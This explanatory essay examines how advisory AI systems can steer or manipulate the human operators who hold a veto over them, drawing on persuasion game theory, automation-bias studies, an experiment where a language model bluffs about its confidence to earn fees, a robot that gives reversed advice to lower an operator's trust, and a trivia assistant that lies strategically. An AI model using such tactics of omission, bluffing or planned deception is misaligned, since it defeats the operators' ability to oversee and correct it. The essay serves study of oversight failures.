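# Advisory AI systems that manipulate the human operator meant to check them

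## The human as the last safeguard, and how advice can shape a veto

Many automated systems are considered acceptably safe because a person can refuse what they propose. A clinician can dismiss a recommended drug, a driver can take back the wheel, and a programmer can decline a command that an AI agent has queued. But the person often judges the proposal by what the same system reports about it, so the system can influence the decision that is meant to check it.

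Suppose a woman works in the control room of a gas pipeline. An alarm has shut a valve two hundred kilometres away, and her software proposes reopening it. Her screen shows a steady pressure curve, the words "probable sensor fault" and two buttons, Approve and Reject. She can press Reject, but the curve, the diagnosis and the proposal all come from one program, and she has no other view of the valve. If the program has left out a reading from a second sensor that shows a leak, she will probably approve, and the log will record that a human authorised the action.

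The software here is an advisor, a system that gives reports, warnings or recommendations to a person who makes a decision or can stop it. The woman is the operator, who receives the advice and holds the veto, the power to stop the action. In its safety argument, the company treats her as a human backstop, someone who will catch the software's errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe human oversight as the common recommendation for automated assistance from healthcare to business, and the EU's AI Act makes it a legal duty for high-risk systems. They object that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable, and that a human in the loop helps only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

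How much safety the operator adds depends on her catch rate, the share of the advisor's wrong outputs that she detects and stops. If ten proposals in a thousand are wrong, one bad action gets through when she catches nine of them, and nine get through when she catches only one. In the pipeline example, her catch rate depends mostly on what the screen shows her, rather than on her training or alertness. To raise it, she would need an independent check, which tests the advice against evidence that the advisor did not select, produce or interpret, such as a phone call to someone standing at the valve.

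### Advice, shared control and traded control

Advice differs from control, which comes in two forms. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, distinguished the two in 1978 while working on remotely operated undersea machines. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they take turns. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies the distinction to cars. A lane-keeping system that adds a gentle torque to the steering wheel shares control, because the driver and the system both turn the wheel and each can sense the other's force. Adaptive cruise control trades control, because the car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises, and the driver takes over again when the car reaches its limits.

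Warnings and decision support are neither shared nor traded control. The machine suggests what a person should or should not do, and she decides and acts on her own. Clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient, is advice in this sense. The categories mix in practice. Under traded control, a driver who has handed control to the car learns from its displays and chimes when to take it back, so she is also receiving advice for much of the journey. De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves, with one arguing that shared control keeps the driver involved enough to catch the automation's errors and another that traded control does more for road safety.

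Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale that runs from full human control to a computer that acts alone. Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calls the scale influential but "mind-limiting", because it has only one dimension. A later refinement, which Sheridan co-wrote, splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This split describes the pipeline operator's position fairly well. She still chooses the action, but the software now acquires and analyses the information, so her choice can be no better than what it gives her.

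### Two kinds of veto

Two neighbouring levels of the scale give the human different vetoes. At one, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", so the action doesn't happen without the human's consent (an approval veto). At the next, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", so the action goes ahead unless the human objects in time (an objection veto).

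If the operator is asleep, an approval veto blocks every action, while an objection veto lets every action through. An advisor's report has to convince her to approve an action under an approval veto, but under an objection veto it only has to avoid alarming her until time runs out, so leaving out a warning can be enough.

Approval vetoes weaken with repetition. People who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests by the company's coding agent to run a command, but rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented. The gap doesn't measure vigilance directly, since most single commands are harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with. Researchers tested vigilance more directly in a controlled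 study, replacing one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most such prompts with an automated check. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers guarding their own projects may do better. But the dangerous command was shown in plain text, and no one had described it as something else, so habit alone seems to have been enough to defeat the veto.

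People also move from an approval veto to an objection veto as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This could be a sensible use of limited attention if what they watch shows them when to interrupt. It may not, since Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

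### Steering, manipulation, honest error and automation bias

An advisor steers the operator whenever it pushes her decision in a particular direction, intentionally or not. Suppose the pipeline company sets its software to favour keeping valves shut when the readings conflict, and tells its staff. The software then steers the operator towards caution, which is acceptable because she knows about it and agrees with it.

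Manipulation means steering the operator's decision to serve an aim she does not know of or share, by bypassing or impairing her own assessment. Suppose the software's vendor earns a fee on every cubic metre of gas that flows, and has set the display to omit readings that would support closing the valve. The operator still reasons, but from evidence the vendor selected to get her approval.

Published definitions of manipulation differ in emphasis. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses the hidden objective towards which an AI system covertly moves its user. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) stress the process. For them, manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which offers evidence that has to survive the person's scrutiny, and coercion, which forcibly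 narrows their choices. In real cases, manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence, for example when an advisor reports only true things but selects them to favour one answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart.

An honest error is a wrong output that serves no aim. For example, a pressure sensor freezes, and the software displays an old reading as current. The error may lead the operator to open a valve tonight, and a similar one may lead them to close it next week. If such errors keep pushing the operator in the same direction, they amount to steering, though still not to manipulation.

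Automation bias is an operator's tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to mention, instead of checking. Suppose the control room has a separate gauge that shows the pressure falling, but the operator approves the software's recommendation without looking at the gauge. The operator's bias lets the software's error through, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

The evidence for automation bias is strongest in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 senior medical students prescribed for simulated patients, sometimes with decision support and sometimes without. In the simplest scenarios, correct support reduced the prescribing errors they missed by 38.3% compared with no support, while incorrect support increased them by 33.3%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which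 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Training in AI does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those whose optional ChatGPT advice contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received clean advice.

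These experiments included far more planted errors than a working product should make, so they are limited evidence about everyday practice. The harm from wrong advice is also hard to measure, because a doctor who agrees with it might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, points to a stricter measure that counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. This isolates the harm the advice did, but it requires the person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which many workplaces never ask for.

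### The means an advisor has

An advisor can change how often the operator presses the Reject button without tampering with the button itself. The most basic way is to choose which facts to report. Omission requires no false statement, and it is hard to catch because nothing on the screen shows that a fact is missing. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, even the comparison group, which never talked to an AI, read information cards that the researchers had picked to favour one option.

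How confident the advice sounds can also influence a veto. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that assured language makes automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. A good track record can have a similar effect. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, to establish the system's credibility, before introducing any wrong ones.

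The way a system frames the options can also shape the operator's decision. A ranked list draws attention to its top entry, and the operator may never think of an option the list leaves out. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that a person can keep formal responsibility for a decision while the system shifts her attention and confidence. Ji's deeper worry is that the system may already have settled what the decision is about, for instance by representing a family's need as a predicted cost.

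People are more likely to agree with a system's answer when they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. Advice that comes very late leaves no time to check it.

The last element is the default, which determines what happens if the operator does nothing. Changing it turns one kind of veto into the other. Operators also change it themselves, often to avoid interruptions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. A user who writes such a rule gives up a future veto before anyone knows what the command will be.

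### Four origins of steering

The steering can originate with a third party. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists attackers who plant instructions in the material an agent reads. It also lists advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers, who shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives. This second group may be harder to police because each of its choices can be legal and look routine. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks on the veto itself, designed to tire out human reviewers with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

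Manipulation can also begin with an instruction, when whoever configures the advisor tells it which way to push. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. They gave a model a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. One version of the instructions told it to use manipulative techniques, while another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The model behaved manipulatively when told to, and it was able to change what participants believed and did. However, how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much participants changed, so an auditor who counts those techniques in a transcript may misjudge their effect on the operator. A trial with 225 physicians also used an AI instructed to mislead.

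An aim learned in training is harder to trace because it can arise without anyone choosing it. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and people tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them. This training can give a model a consistent tendency to favour whatever pleases its user. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers also train on the approvals of tired overseers, poor oversight reinforces itself. The resulting system could be very good at getting approval.

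The remaining origin is an unintentional design fault. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when set to one task, leave out safety-critical findings they would otherwise have reported. The paper predicts that a clinician who trusts the model will miss the finding too. A different fault, found in vehicles and aircraft, is mode confusion, where the person believes the automation is in one state while it is in another. De Winter and colleagues note that drivers struggle to tell which of a car's assistance systems are active, and that investigators have linked mode errors to aviation accidents.

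These origins can overlap, as when a vendor with a commercial aim writes the instruction. For some systems the origin is disputed. The aviation cases, including the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, and most of the driving cases are either design faults or disputed in this way, so it would be wrong to call them manipulation.

Accidents are relevant even when nobody intended to mislead the operator, because the operator's position does not depend on anyone's motive. A pilot with a misleading display and a few seconds to act has the same evidence whether the display is badly designed or rigged. Accident investigations also often reconstruct what the operator saw and when, in more detail than most experiments can offer. But accidents probably make the veto look more reliable than it would be against deliberate manipulation. Some of the errors a fault produces will look odd enough to make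 a person stop and check, while someone who wants the operator's approval can keep such errors off the screen.

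## A truthful advisor and a rational operator: a worked model

An advisor can steer an operator without making a false statement or exploiting any weakness in her reasoning. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report every result. The judge knows that he wants convictions, and she weighs the evidence correctly by the rules of probability. He can still choose an investigation that leads her to convict 60% of defendants.

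The same numbers can be applied to the pipeline control room. Suppose the software proposes reopening a valve 100 times, and 30 of the reopenings are safe. The vendor earns a fee on the gas that flows, so it wants every reopening approved, but this time the operator knows about the fee. She also knows that only 30 of the reopenings are safe. She considers an unsafe reopening and a needless refusal equally bad, so she approves a reopening whenever it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no further information, she refuses all 100.

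The vendor now builds in a leak test and sets its sensitivity so that only large leaks trip it. The test reads "clear" for all 30 safe reopenings and for 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, and the software reports every reading truthfully. When the operator sees "clear", she knows that half of such cases are safe, which just meets her standard. She therefore approves 60 reopenings, 30 of them unsafe.

| Test | Approved | Unsafe but approved | Safe but refused | Correct decisions |
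|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The vendor's | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect one | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The test removed 30 needless refusals but added 30 unsafe approvals, so the operator does no better by her own standard than if she had refused everything. People living near the pipeline may consider an unsafe approval worse than a needless refusal.

Her veto still does some good. If the software could act alone on the vendor's behalf, all 70 unsafe valves would open, and she keeps 40 of them shut. The log would also make her look like a better check than she is, since it would show 40 refusals, all correct. Flagging a safe reopening would lose the vendor an approval and gain it nothing, so a vendor that designs the test well makes sure she refuses only what is certainly unsafe.

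This is clearly steering, but less clearly manipulation. The operator doesn't share the vendor's aim, but she knows about it, and nothing impairs her judgement. The vendor has only limited the evidence available to her.

### Where the 3/7 comes from

Let q be the share of unsafe reopenings that the test passes as clear. Out of 100 proposals, "clear" then appears 30 + 70q times, and 30 of those are safe. The operator approves if

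30 / (30 + 70q) ≥ 1/2,

which means 70q ≤ 30, or q ≤ 3/7. The vendor wants q as high as possible and sets it at exactly 3/7, which lets through 30 unsafe cases. At that point she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the vendor prefers. The assumption matters little, because a vendor that passed 29 unsafe cases would break the tie and lose one approval.

A stricter operator gets a better test. If she counts an unsafe reopening as nine times worse than a needless refusal, she needs 90% confidence to approve, and the vendor can pass only about 3 unsafe cases alongside the 30 safe ones. She reopens far fewer unsafe valves, but she still gains nothing by her own accounting, because 3⅓ errors at nine times the weight cancel the 30 needless refusals she avoided.

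The vendor has a reason to inform the operator only when she would otherwise refuse, so the example assumes that most proposals are unsafe. If 990 of 1,000 proposals were safe and she weighed both errors equally, she would approve all of them without a test, and the vendor would do best not to supply one.

As Kamenica and Gentzkow note, a little extra evidence helps her when she sees "clear", because she is already close to refusing. If she phones a technician who spots one leak in ten, she stops 3 of the 30 unsafe cases marked "clear", and her correct decisions rise from 70 to 73.

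The gain disappears if the vendor knows about the phone call when it designs the test. The vendor can then pass about 33 unsafe cases, expecting the technician to catch 3, so 30 get through as before. In this model, the operator gains against a vendor that planned for the call only if the technician can catch more than 40 of the 70 leaks unaided. An independent check therefore helps the operator most when it is strong or when the vendor doesn't expect it.

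### What happens if the vendor can change its mind

All of this assumes commitment, which means that the vendor fixes the test in advance, the operator knows how it works, and the software passes on whatever result the test gives. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where rules or records enforce it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as one in any other communication game, so no other kind of report could get the vendor more than 60 approvals from this operator.

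Without commitment, the vendor could set the screen to show "clear" whatever the test found. Economists call messages like this cheap talk, because sending them has no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can verify them. A rational operator would see that the vendor always prefers "clear", ignore the word and refuse all 100. So the vendor benefits from being bound to an honest test. A trusting operator who had not thought this through would approve all 100.

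Cheap talk can carry some information when the sender and receiver partly agree. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. They found that the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the number, and that reports can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

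Suppose the operator has to set a flow rate between 0 and 100% of capacity. The software can identify the right rate, any rate is equally likely, and the vendor always wants a rate ten points higher than the right one. If she took an exact figure at face value, the vendor would add ten points. By the standard formula in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course by Wolitzky (2024), the software can credibly convey only whether the right rate is below or above 30%. She then sets the rate at 15% or 65%, the middle of the reported range. When the right rate is 30%, the vendor wants 40%, which is equally far from both settings, so it has no reason to misreport which side the rate is on. If the vendor wanted a rate 25 or more points too high, no report would be credible.

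A second advisor can change this even if it has the same bias. Wolitzky describes a case in which two senders both know the truth and the receiver can take an action they both dislike. In the control room, that action is refusal. If the operator approves only when two vendors' systems both report "safe", neither vendor can gain by misreporting alone, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium. There are other equilibria, though, and two vendors that coordinated their reports could defeat the arrangement.

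Real products probably fall between commitment and cheap talk. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a report follows the announced rule with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the interested party wants, and the reader can't tell which. In Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the sender can lie, but lying lowers its payoff. A frozen software version tested by an outside laboratory comes close to commitment, while a hosted service that the vendor can change at any time is nearer to cheap talk.

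### Formal and real authority

In the control room, the company has given the operator the right to decide, but the vendor's choice of test determines most of what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, a boss can overrule a subordinate, and both can put effort into learning which projects are good. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she "rubber-stamps" his proposal, because overruling him blindly would probably be worse.

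If she learns the facts in 20% of cases and he learns them in 90%, she decides on her own knowledge 20% of the time and approves his proposal without knowing the facts herself 72% of the time. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to propose anything. Overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate because they leave her less time to learn the facts.

Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that the result depends on the boss preferring the subordinate's project to no project. If some projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows evidence that rules those out. This is the most useful function of a veto in their model, but it works only when she can verify the evidence. A pipeline operator could refuse every recommendation to reopen the pipeline that comes without a raw reading from a second sensor. Demanding that the software be more certain would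 not help her, because she could not verify the certainty it reported.

Formal authority can also reduce what a boss learns from her subordinates. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from hers may withhold information that would help her investigate, because an informed boss is more likely to overrule him. The model describes employees, who also lose initiative when a boss supervises them closely. Software need not lose initiative, but its vendor can have the same reason as the subordinate to keep the operator uninformed.

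### The Confidence Game

In the models so far, the operator decides only once. If she decides repeatedly, she can learn from the results, and a dishonest advisor might lose her trust. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) examine how far this learning protects her.

A user has one task in each of two rounds. She can do it herself, which always works, or pay an AI agent a fee to do it, which may fail. Before she chooses, the agent reports whether its chance of success is high or low. Finishing a task is worth 1.00 to her, doing it herself takes 0.50 worth of effort, and the fee is 0.10. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Delegating therefore earns her an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, while doing either herself earns 0.50. She should delegate when the agent's chance of success exceeds 60%.

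The agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds. It may be honest, in which case it always reports its true chance of success, or strategic, in which case it reports whatever earns the most in fees. It may also be more or less able. 80% of an able agent's tasks are easy, compared with 20% of a less able agent's. The user can't see which kind of agent she has. She starts with a belief about its honesty and another about its ability, and updates both after each round.

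Suppose the operator believed every report was honest. If a task failed after a high report, she would put it down to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task could claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no reputation for honesty when the task failed. Her belief would make lying safe, so honest reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium.

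The agent bluffs on every hard task if its reputation would survive a failure. If one failure would end the relationship, a bluff earns the fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. Let d be the weight the agent puts on the present round, with 1 − d on the next. Bluffing every time is then the better choice when d > 0.85(1 − d), or d above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It can't stop entirely, because the user would then read every failure as bad luck again. In this range, more trust generally means more bluffing, except where the user would also stop trusting an agent that reported low confidence.

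### Refusals leave no evidence

The user sees how the agent performs only when she delegates. If she refuses, the agent never attempts the task, and she learns nothing about whether it would have succeeded.

When a human vetoes an action, no one sees what it would have done. If the pipeline operator refuses 40 reopenings, the valves stay shut, and the log can't show whether any of them would have been safe. An unsafe approval may cause a leak that someone notices, so an auditor can count the harmful actions the operator let through. To calculate her catch rate, the auditor also has to find out how many of her refusals stopped a real error, for instance by investigating a sample of them.

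An advisor that expects to fail can exploit the gap by reporting low confidence, so that the user refuses it and its record stays clean. Arghal and colleagues cite an earlier model in which experts advise against action for this reason, since nobody can test that advice once the client has followed it. In their own game, the agent also loses its fee when the user refuses it, so reporting low confidence on an easy task can benefit the agent only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

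Refusing everything is therefore a poor way to learn whom to trust. The user in the model never delegates just to find out how good the agent is. A more far-sighted user would sometimes accept a risky task to learn this.

### A language model in the agent's place

The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI. They told it the payoffs, how much the user trusted it and its true chance of success on the task, so a false report could not come from misjudging that chance. They ran 4,000 trials across 100 combinations of trust and patience. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

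The model bluffed less often than an ideal strategist would have. In the 16 combinations where the user trusted the agent enough to delegate and the present fee counted most, the equilibrium strategy is to bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on 72% of them. In cases where the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. If this underestimate explains the shortfall, a model that predicted its user's responses more accurately would mislead her more often.

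Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much users lose to the agent's bluffing. They measured the loss as a share of the gains from delegation, meaning how much better off a user is with only honest agents than doing every task herself. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of those gains. A user who knows how often the agent bluffs could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to recover the rest.

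A simplified case shows why. An agent that is certainly strategic has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and it reports high confidence on all the easy tasks and 28 of the hard ones. About 47 of these 78 tasks would succeed, or 60%, which is almost exactly the rate at which the user is indifferent to delegating. Knowing that the agent overstates its confidence doesn't help her, because she can't tell the 28 hard tasks from the 50 easy ones. Like the pipeline operator, she can only accept or refuse the whole group, and she gains nothing either way. The average losses are smaller because they include honest agents.

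More capable agents reduce the harm. When every agent is strategic and none is able, the face-value user loses more than five times the possible gains, so she would be much better off without an agent. When all are able, she still loses 36% of the possible gains. She breaks even when about 64% of agents are able.

The researchers also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, it averaged 82% confidence and was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Its accuracy on answers given with at least 90% confidence fell from 87% to 74%. That drop may be the most worrying result for an operator, because she is least likely to check those answers.

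The researchers tested one model, and they told it that it was strategic and should maximise its fees. The results show that a model can bluff under such an incentive, but they don't measure how often deployed systems do so unprompted. The bluffing rate also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% across the five versions with usable results. The headline figures come from the version with the least bluffing. The researchers used a formula in place of a user in the cost calculation, and they assumed the agent's behaviour in the second round instead of measuring it.

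The game leaves out much of an operator's real work. Its user performs every task perfectly when she does it herself, but a clinician who rejects a recommendation can still make her own mistake. The user learns at once whether a delegated task succeeded, while a small pipeline leak or a wrong prescription may go unnoticed for months. If the task fails, she loses only the fee and the reward, whereas an unsafe valve can injure people who had no say in the decision. The agent is also told exactly how much the user trusts it, which a real advisor would have to estimate from her behaviour, as some robots already do.

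Both the game and the persuasion model also give the operator unlimited time and perfect arithmetic. She never tires of prompts or mistakes fluent language for accuracy, so a real operator with the same screen would probably catch less. But she lacks most of the remedies people have at work. She can't open the software to see how it reached its report, ask a colleague or complain to a regulator, and the agent faces no penalty for a bluff beyond losing her business.

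## A scouting robot that plans around its operator's trust

An advisor can mislead an operator even when it fully shares her goals. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a mission in which a robot and a person search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot enters each site first, scans it and advises the person whether to put on protective gear. The gear is heavy and slows her down, but without it a threat will injure her. The robot shares the team's goal of finishing quickly with little harm to her. Although nobody instructs it to deceive her, its best plan under one assumption about her behaviour includes advising the opposite of what its scan indicates.

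### The planning problem

The simulation combines injury and lost time into a single penalty. At a site with a threat, the team loses 61 points if she wears the gear and 110 if she doesn't. At a site without one, it loses 50 points with the gear and 6 without. She should therefore wear it whenever a threat is more than about 47% likely. An intelligence report gives a rough estimate of that likelihood before the mission, and the robot's scan gives a better one.

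The robot also estimates how much she trusts it, using a Beta distribution, a probability curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Average trust is α/(α + β). Advice that matches what she finds at the site adds 10 to α, and a mismatch adds 20 to β, because people react more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes. If α is 30 and β is 70, her average trust is 0.3. One success raises it to 0.36, and one failure lowers it to 0.25.

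The chance that she follows a recommendation equals her average trust. At each site, the planner calculates, for each of the two possible recommendations, how likely she is to follow it, the expected loss at that site, and how much she will trust the robot afterwards. It then adds the expected loss at the remaining sites given that level of trust, discounted by 10% per site, and picks the recommendation with the lower total. Her trust matters in this calculation only because it affects what she does in response to the robot's advice.

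### Two ways to distrust a robot

The researchers compared two assumptions about what the operator does when she doesn't follow the robot's advice. Under one, she uses her own judgment, based on the intelligence report. Suppose her trust is 0.3, the robot is sure there is a threat, and the report makes her 60% likely to choose the gear on her own. If the robot advises her to wear it, she does so 72% of the time: 30% from following the advice, plus 60% of the remaining 70%. If the robot advises against it, she wears it 42% of the time. The difference between these two probabilities always equals her trust, so false advice can only make the right choice less likely.

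Under the other assumption, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Honest advice then leads to the right action 30% of the time, and reversed advice 70% of the time. Reversing the advice lowers the expected loss at the site from about 95 points to 76, so the robot tells her to leave the gear off to get her to put it on.

The second operator uses her veto constantly, but when she refuses, she does what the robot planned. Someone auditing the log would find that she rejected about 70% of the wrong recommendations and might call her an excellent check on the robot. When the first operator refuses, she decides using evidence that the robot did not produce, so the robot does best by advising her honestly.

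### Lowering trust on purpose

An operator who does the opposite of a recommendation when she distrusts it is hardest to steer when her trust is 0.5, because either recommendation then leads to the right action half the time. She becomes more predictable as her trust moves away from 0.5 in either direction, so a trust of 0.1 is about as useful to the planner as a trust of 0.9.

Distrust also builds faster than trust. Suppose α and β are both 50. After one correct recommendation her trust is 0.55, and honest advice at the next site would work 55% of the time. After one wrong recommendation it is 0.42, and reversed advice would work 58% of the time. The planner therefore misleads her at neutral trust, and even slightly above it, to lower her trust before later sites. This reason doesn't apply at the last site.

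Once her trust is low, the behaviour reinforces itself. Recommending the wrong action makes her more likely to take the right one. When she sees that the advice was wrong, she trusts the robot less and becomes more likely to do the opposite of what it recommends next time.

### A bonus for correct advice

To correct this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for every recommendation that turned out to match the site, since such recommendations raise trust. The bonus falls from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing by the last, so it rewards building trust most at the early sites. They simulated 10,000 missions for each combination of robot and operator. The table gives average costs for a robot with an accurate scanner and an operator whose trust starts at 0.33.

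| How the robot plans | Cost if she does the opposite | Cost if she uses her own judgment | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects her to do the opposite | 768 | 809 | 0.22 |
| Expects the opposite, with the bonus | 833 | 763 | 0.35 |
| Expects her to use her own judgment | 878 | 711 | 0.48 |

With an operator who did the opposite, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 and increased the cost of the mission by about 8%. The bonus seems to have restored honesty only partly, since the robot in the last row, which had no reason to mislead her, ended with a trust of 0.48. When trust started at 0.67 instead, the bonus raised the cost only from 798 to 801.

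Misjudging the operator also made the mission go worse. If she used her own judgment but the robot expected her to do the opposite of what it advised, the result was 98 points worse than with honest advice. This matters because there is little evidence that people do the opposite of what a robot says. The assumption comes from research on how people treat one another, and no human took part in the simulations.

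Whether the robot manipulates her is debatable. They have the same final aim, but she doesn't know that the robot is trying to lower her trust, and the method would fail if she worked that out.

The size of the bonus was a guess. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to limit in advance how much performance it could sacrifice. They rewarded the robot for changes in a quantity that rises with the operator's good experiences. Apart from discounting, the total bonus then depends only on the quantity's starting and ending values, because the changes in between cancel out. A designer can choose the largest acceptable loss of performance and calculate the bonus from it. In a new simulation, a limit of 30 points made the robot honest in more situations, and a limit of 300 made it honest in most of them.

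Both bonuses depend on the operator finding out at every site whether the advice was right. If she can't, a robot rewarded for her trust might gain more by hiding its mistakes. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a model of how people's trust changes after a delivery robot makes an error. A person with high trust kept it with probability 0.88 if the robot denied the mistake and 0.83 if it explained the mistake in detail. Denial did nothing to win back someone who already distrusted the robot, while an explanation won them back 10% of the time.

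### Planning around real people's beliefs

Later work has tried this kind of planning on people. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to drive in a simulator while an automated car repeatedly merged into their lane. One version of the car planned to be predictable, and drivers gradually learned to exploit it by not letting it in. Another planned to keep drivers unsure whether it would yield. They gave way to it more but trusted it less, giving it a median rating of 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the predictable car. A third version switched between the two approaches, and drivers gave way about as much as they did to the unpredictable car, with a median trust rating of 3. The study shows that a planner can use a model of people's beliefs to change what they do, even when they trust it less, though this car was competing with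 drivers for road space, not advising them.

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant the opposite goal from its team's. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of trivia with the assistant. In every round, the players answered individually, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had placed on whoever was right, so the players could overrule the assistant by giving it none.

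For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the remaining 15, it tried to lower the team's score without the players' knowledge. Before each answer, it used a model of how the players' trust would change to judge whether the damage from a lie would outweigh the loss of trust. When it lied, it sided with the most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong in that round, so the false answer had a trusted human's support.

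The researchers tried two models of trust. One extended the scouting mission's Beta model to several people, and the other was a small neural network trained on how players had divided their points. According to Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, a summary of the ICLR 2026 conference version, scores fell by 24% for the 13 teams that faced the neural network and by 15% for the 12 that faced the Beta model. The 24% drop was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the 15% drop could have been chance (p = 0.12).

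These figures probably overstate the strategy's effect. The baseline was the first ten rounds, when the teams had a fairly accurate assistant, so part of the drop may come from losing its help. A group whose assistant made random mistakes would have separated the two effects.

Players who faced the neural network gave the assistant's answers fewer points as the attack went on, but Musaffar and colleagues concluded that this distrust came too late, after the assistant had done significant harm. Players also failed to shift their trust towards their best teammate. They learned the correct answer after every round, but an operator in a hospital or control room often would not. Slower feedback would make lies harder to notice, though it would also give the assistant less information for its model of the operator's trust.

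An outside observer may need several rounds too. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave language models the records of these games without the trivia questions. Given ten rounds, the better models could tell a helpful assistant from a hostile one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but two-thirds of an attack would be over by then. Every model without extra training labelled the assistant helpful when given only one round.

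### Training on users' approval

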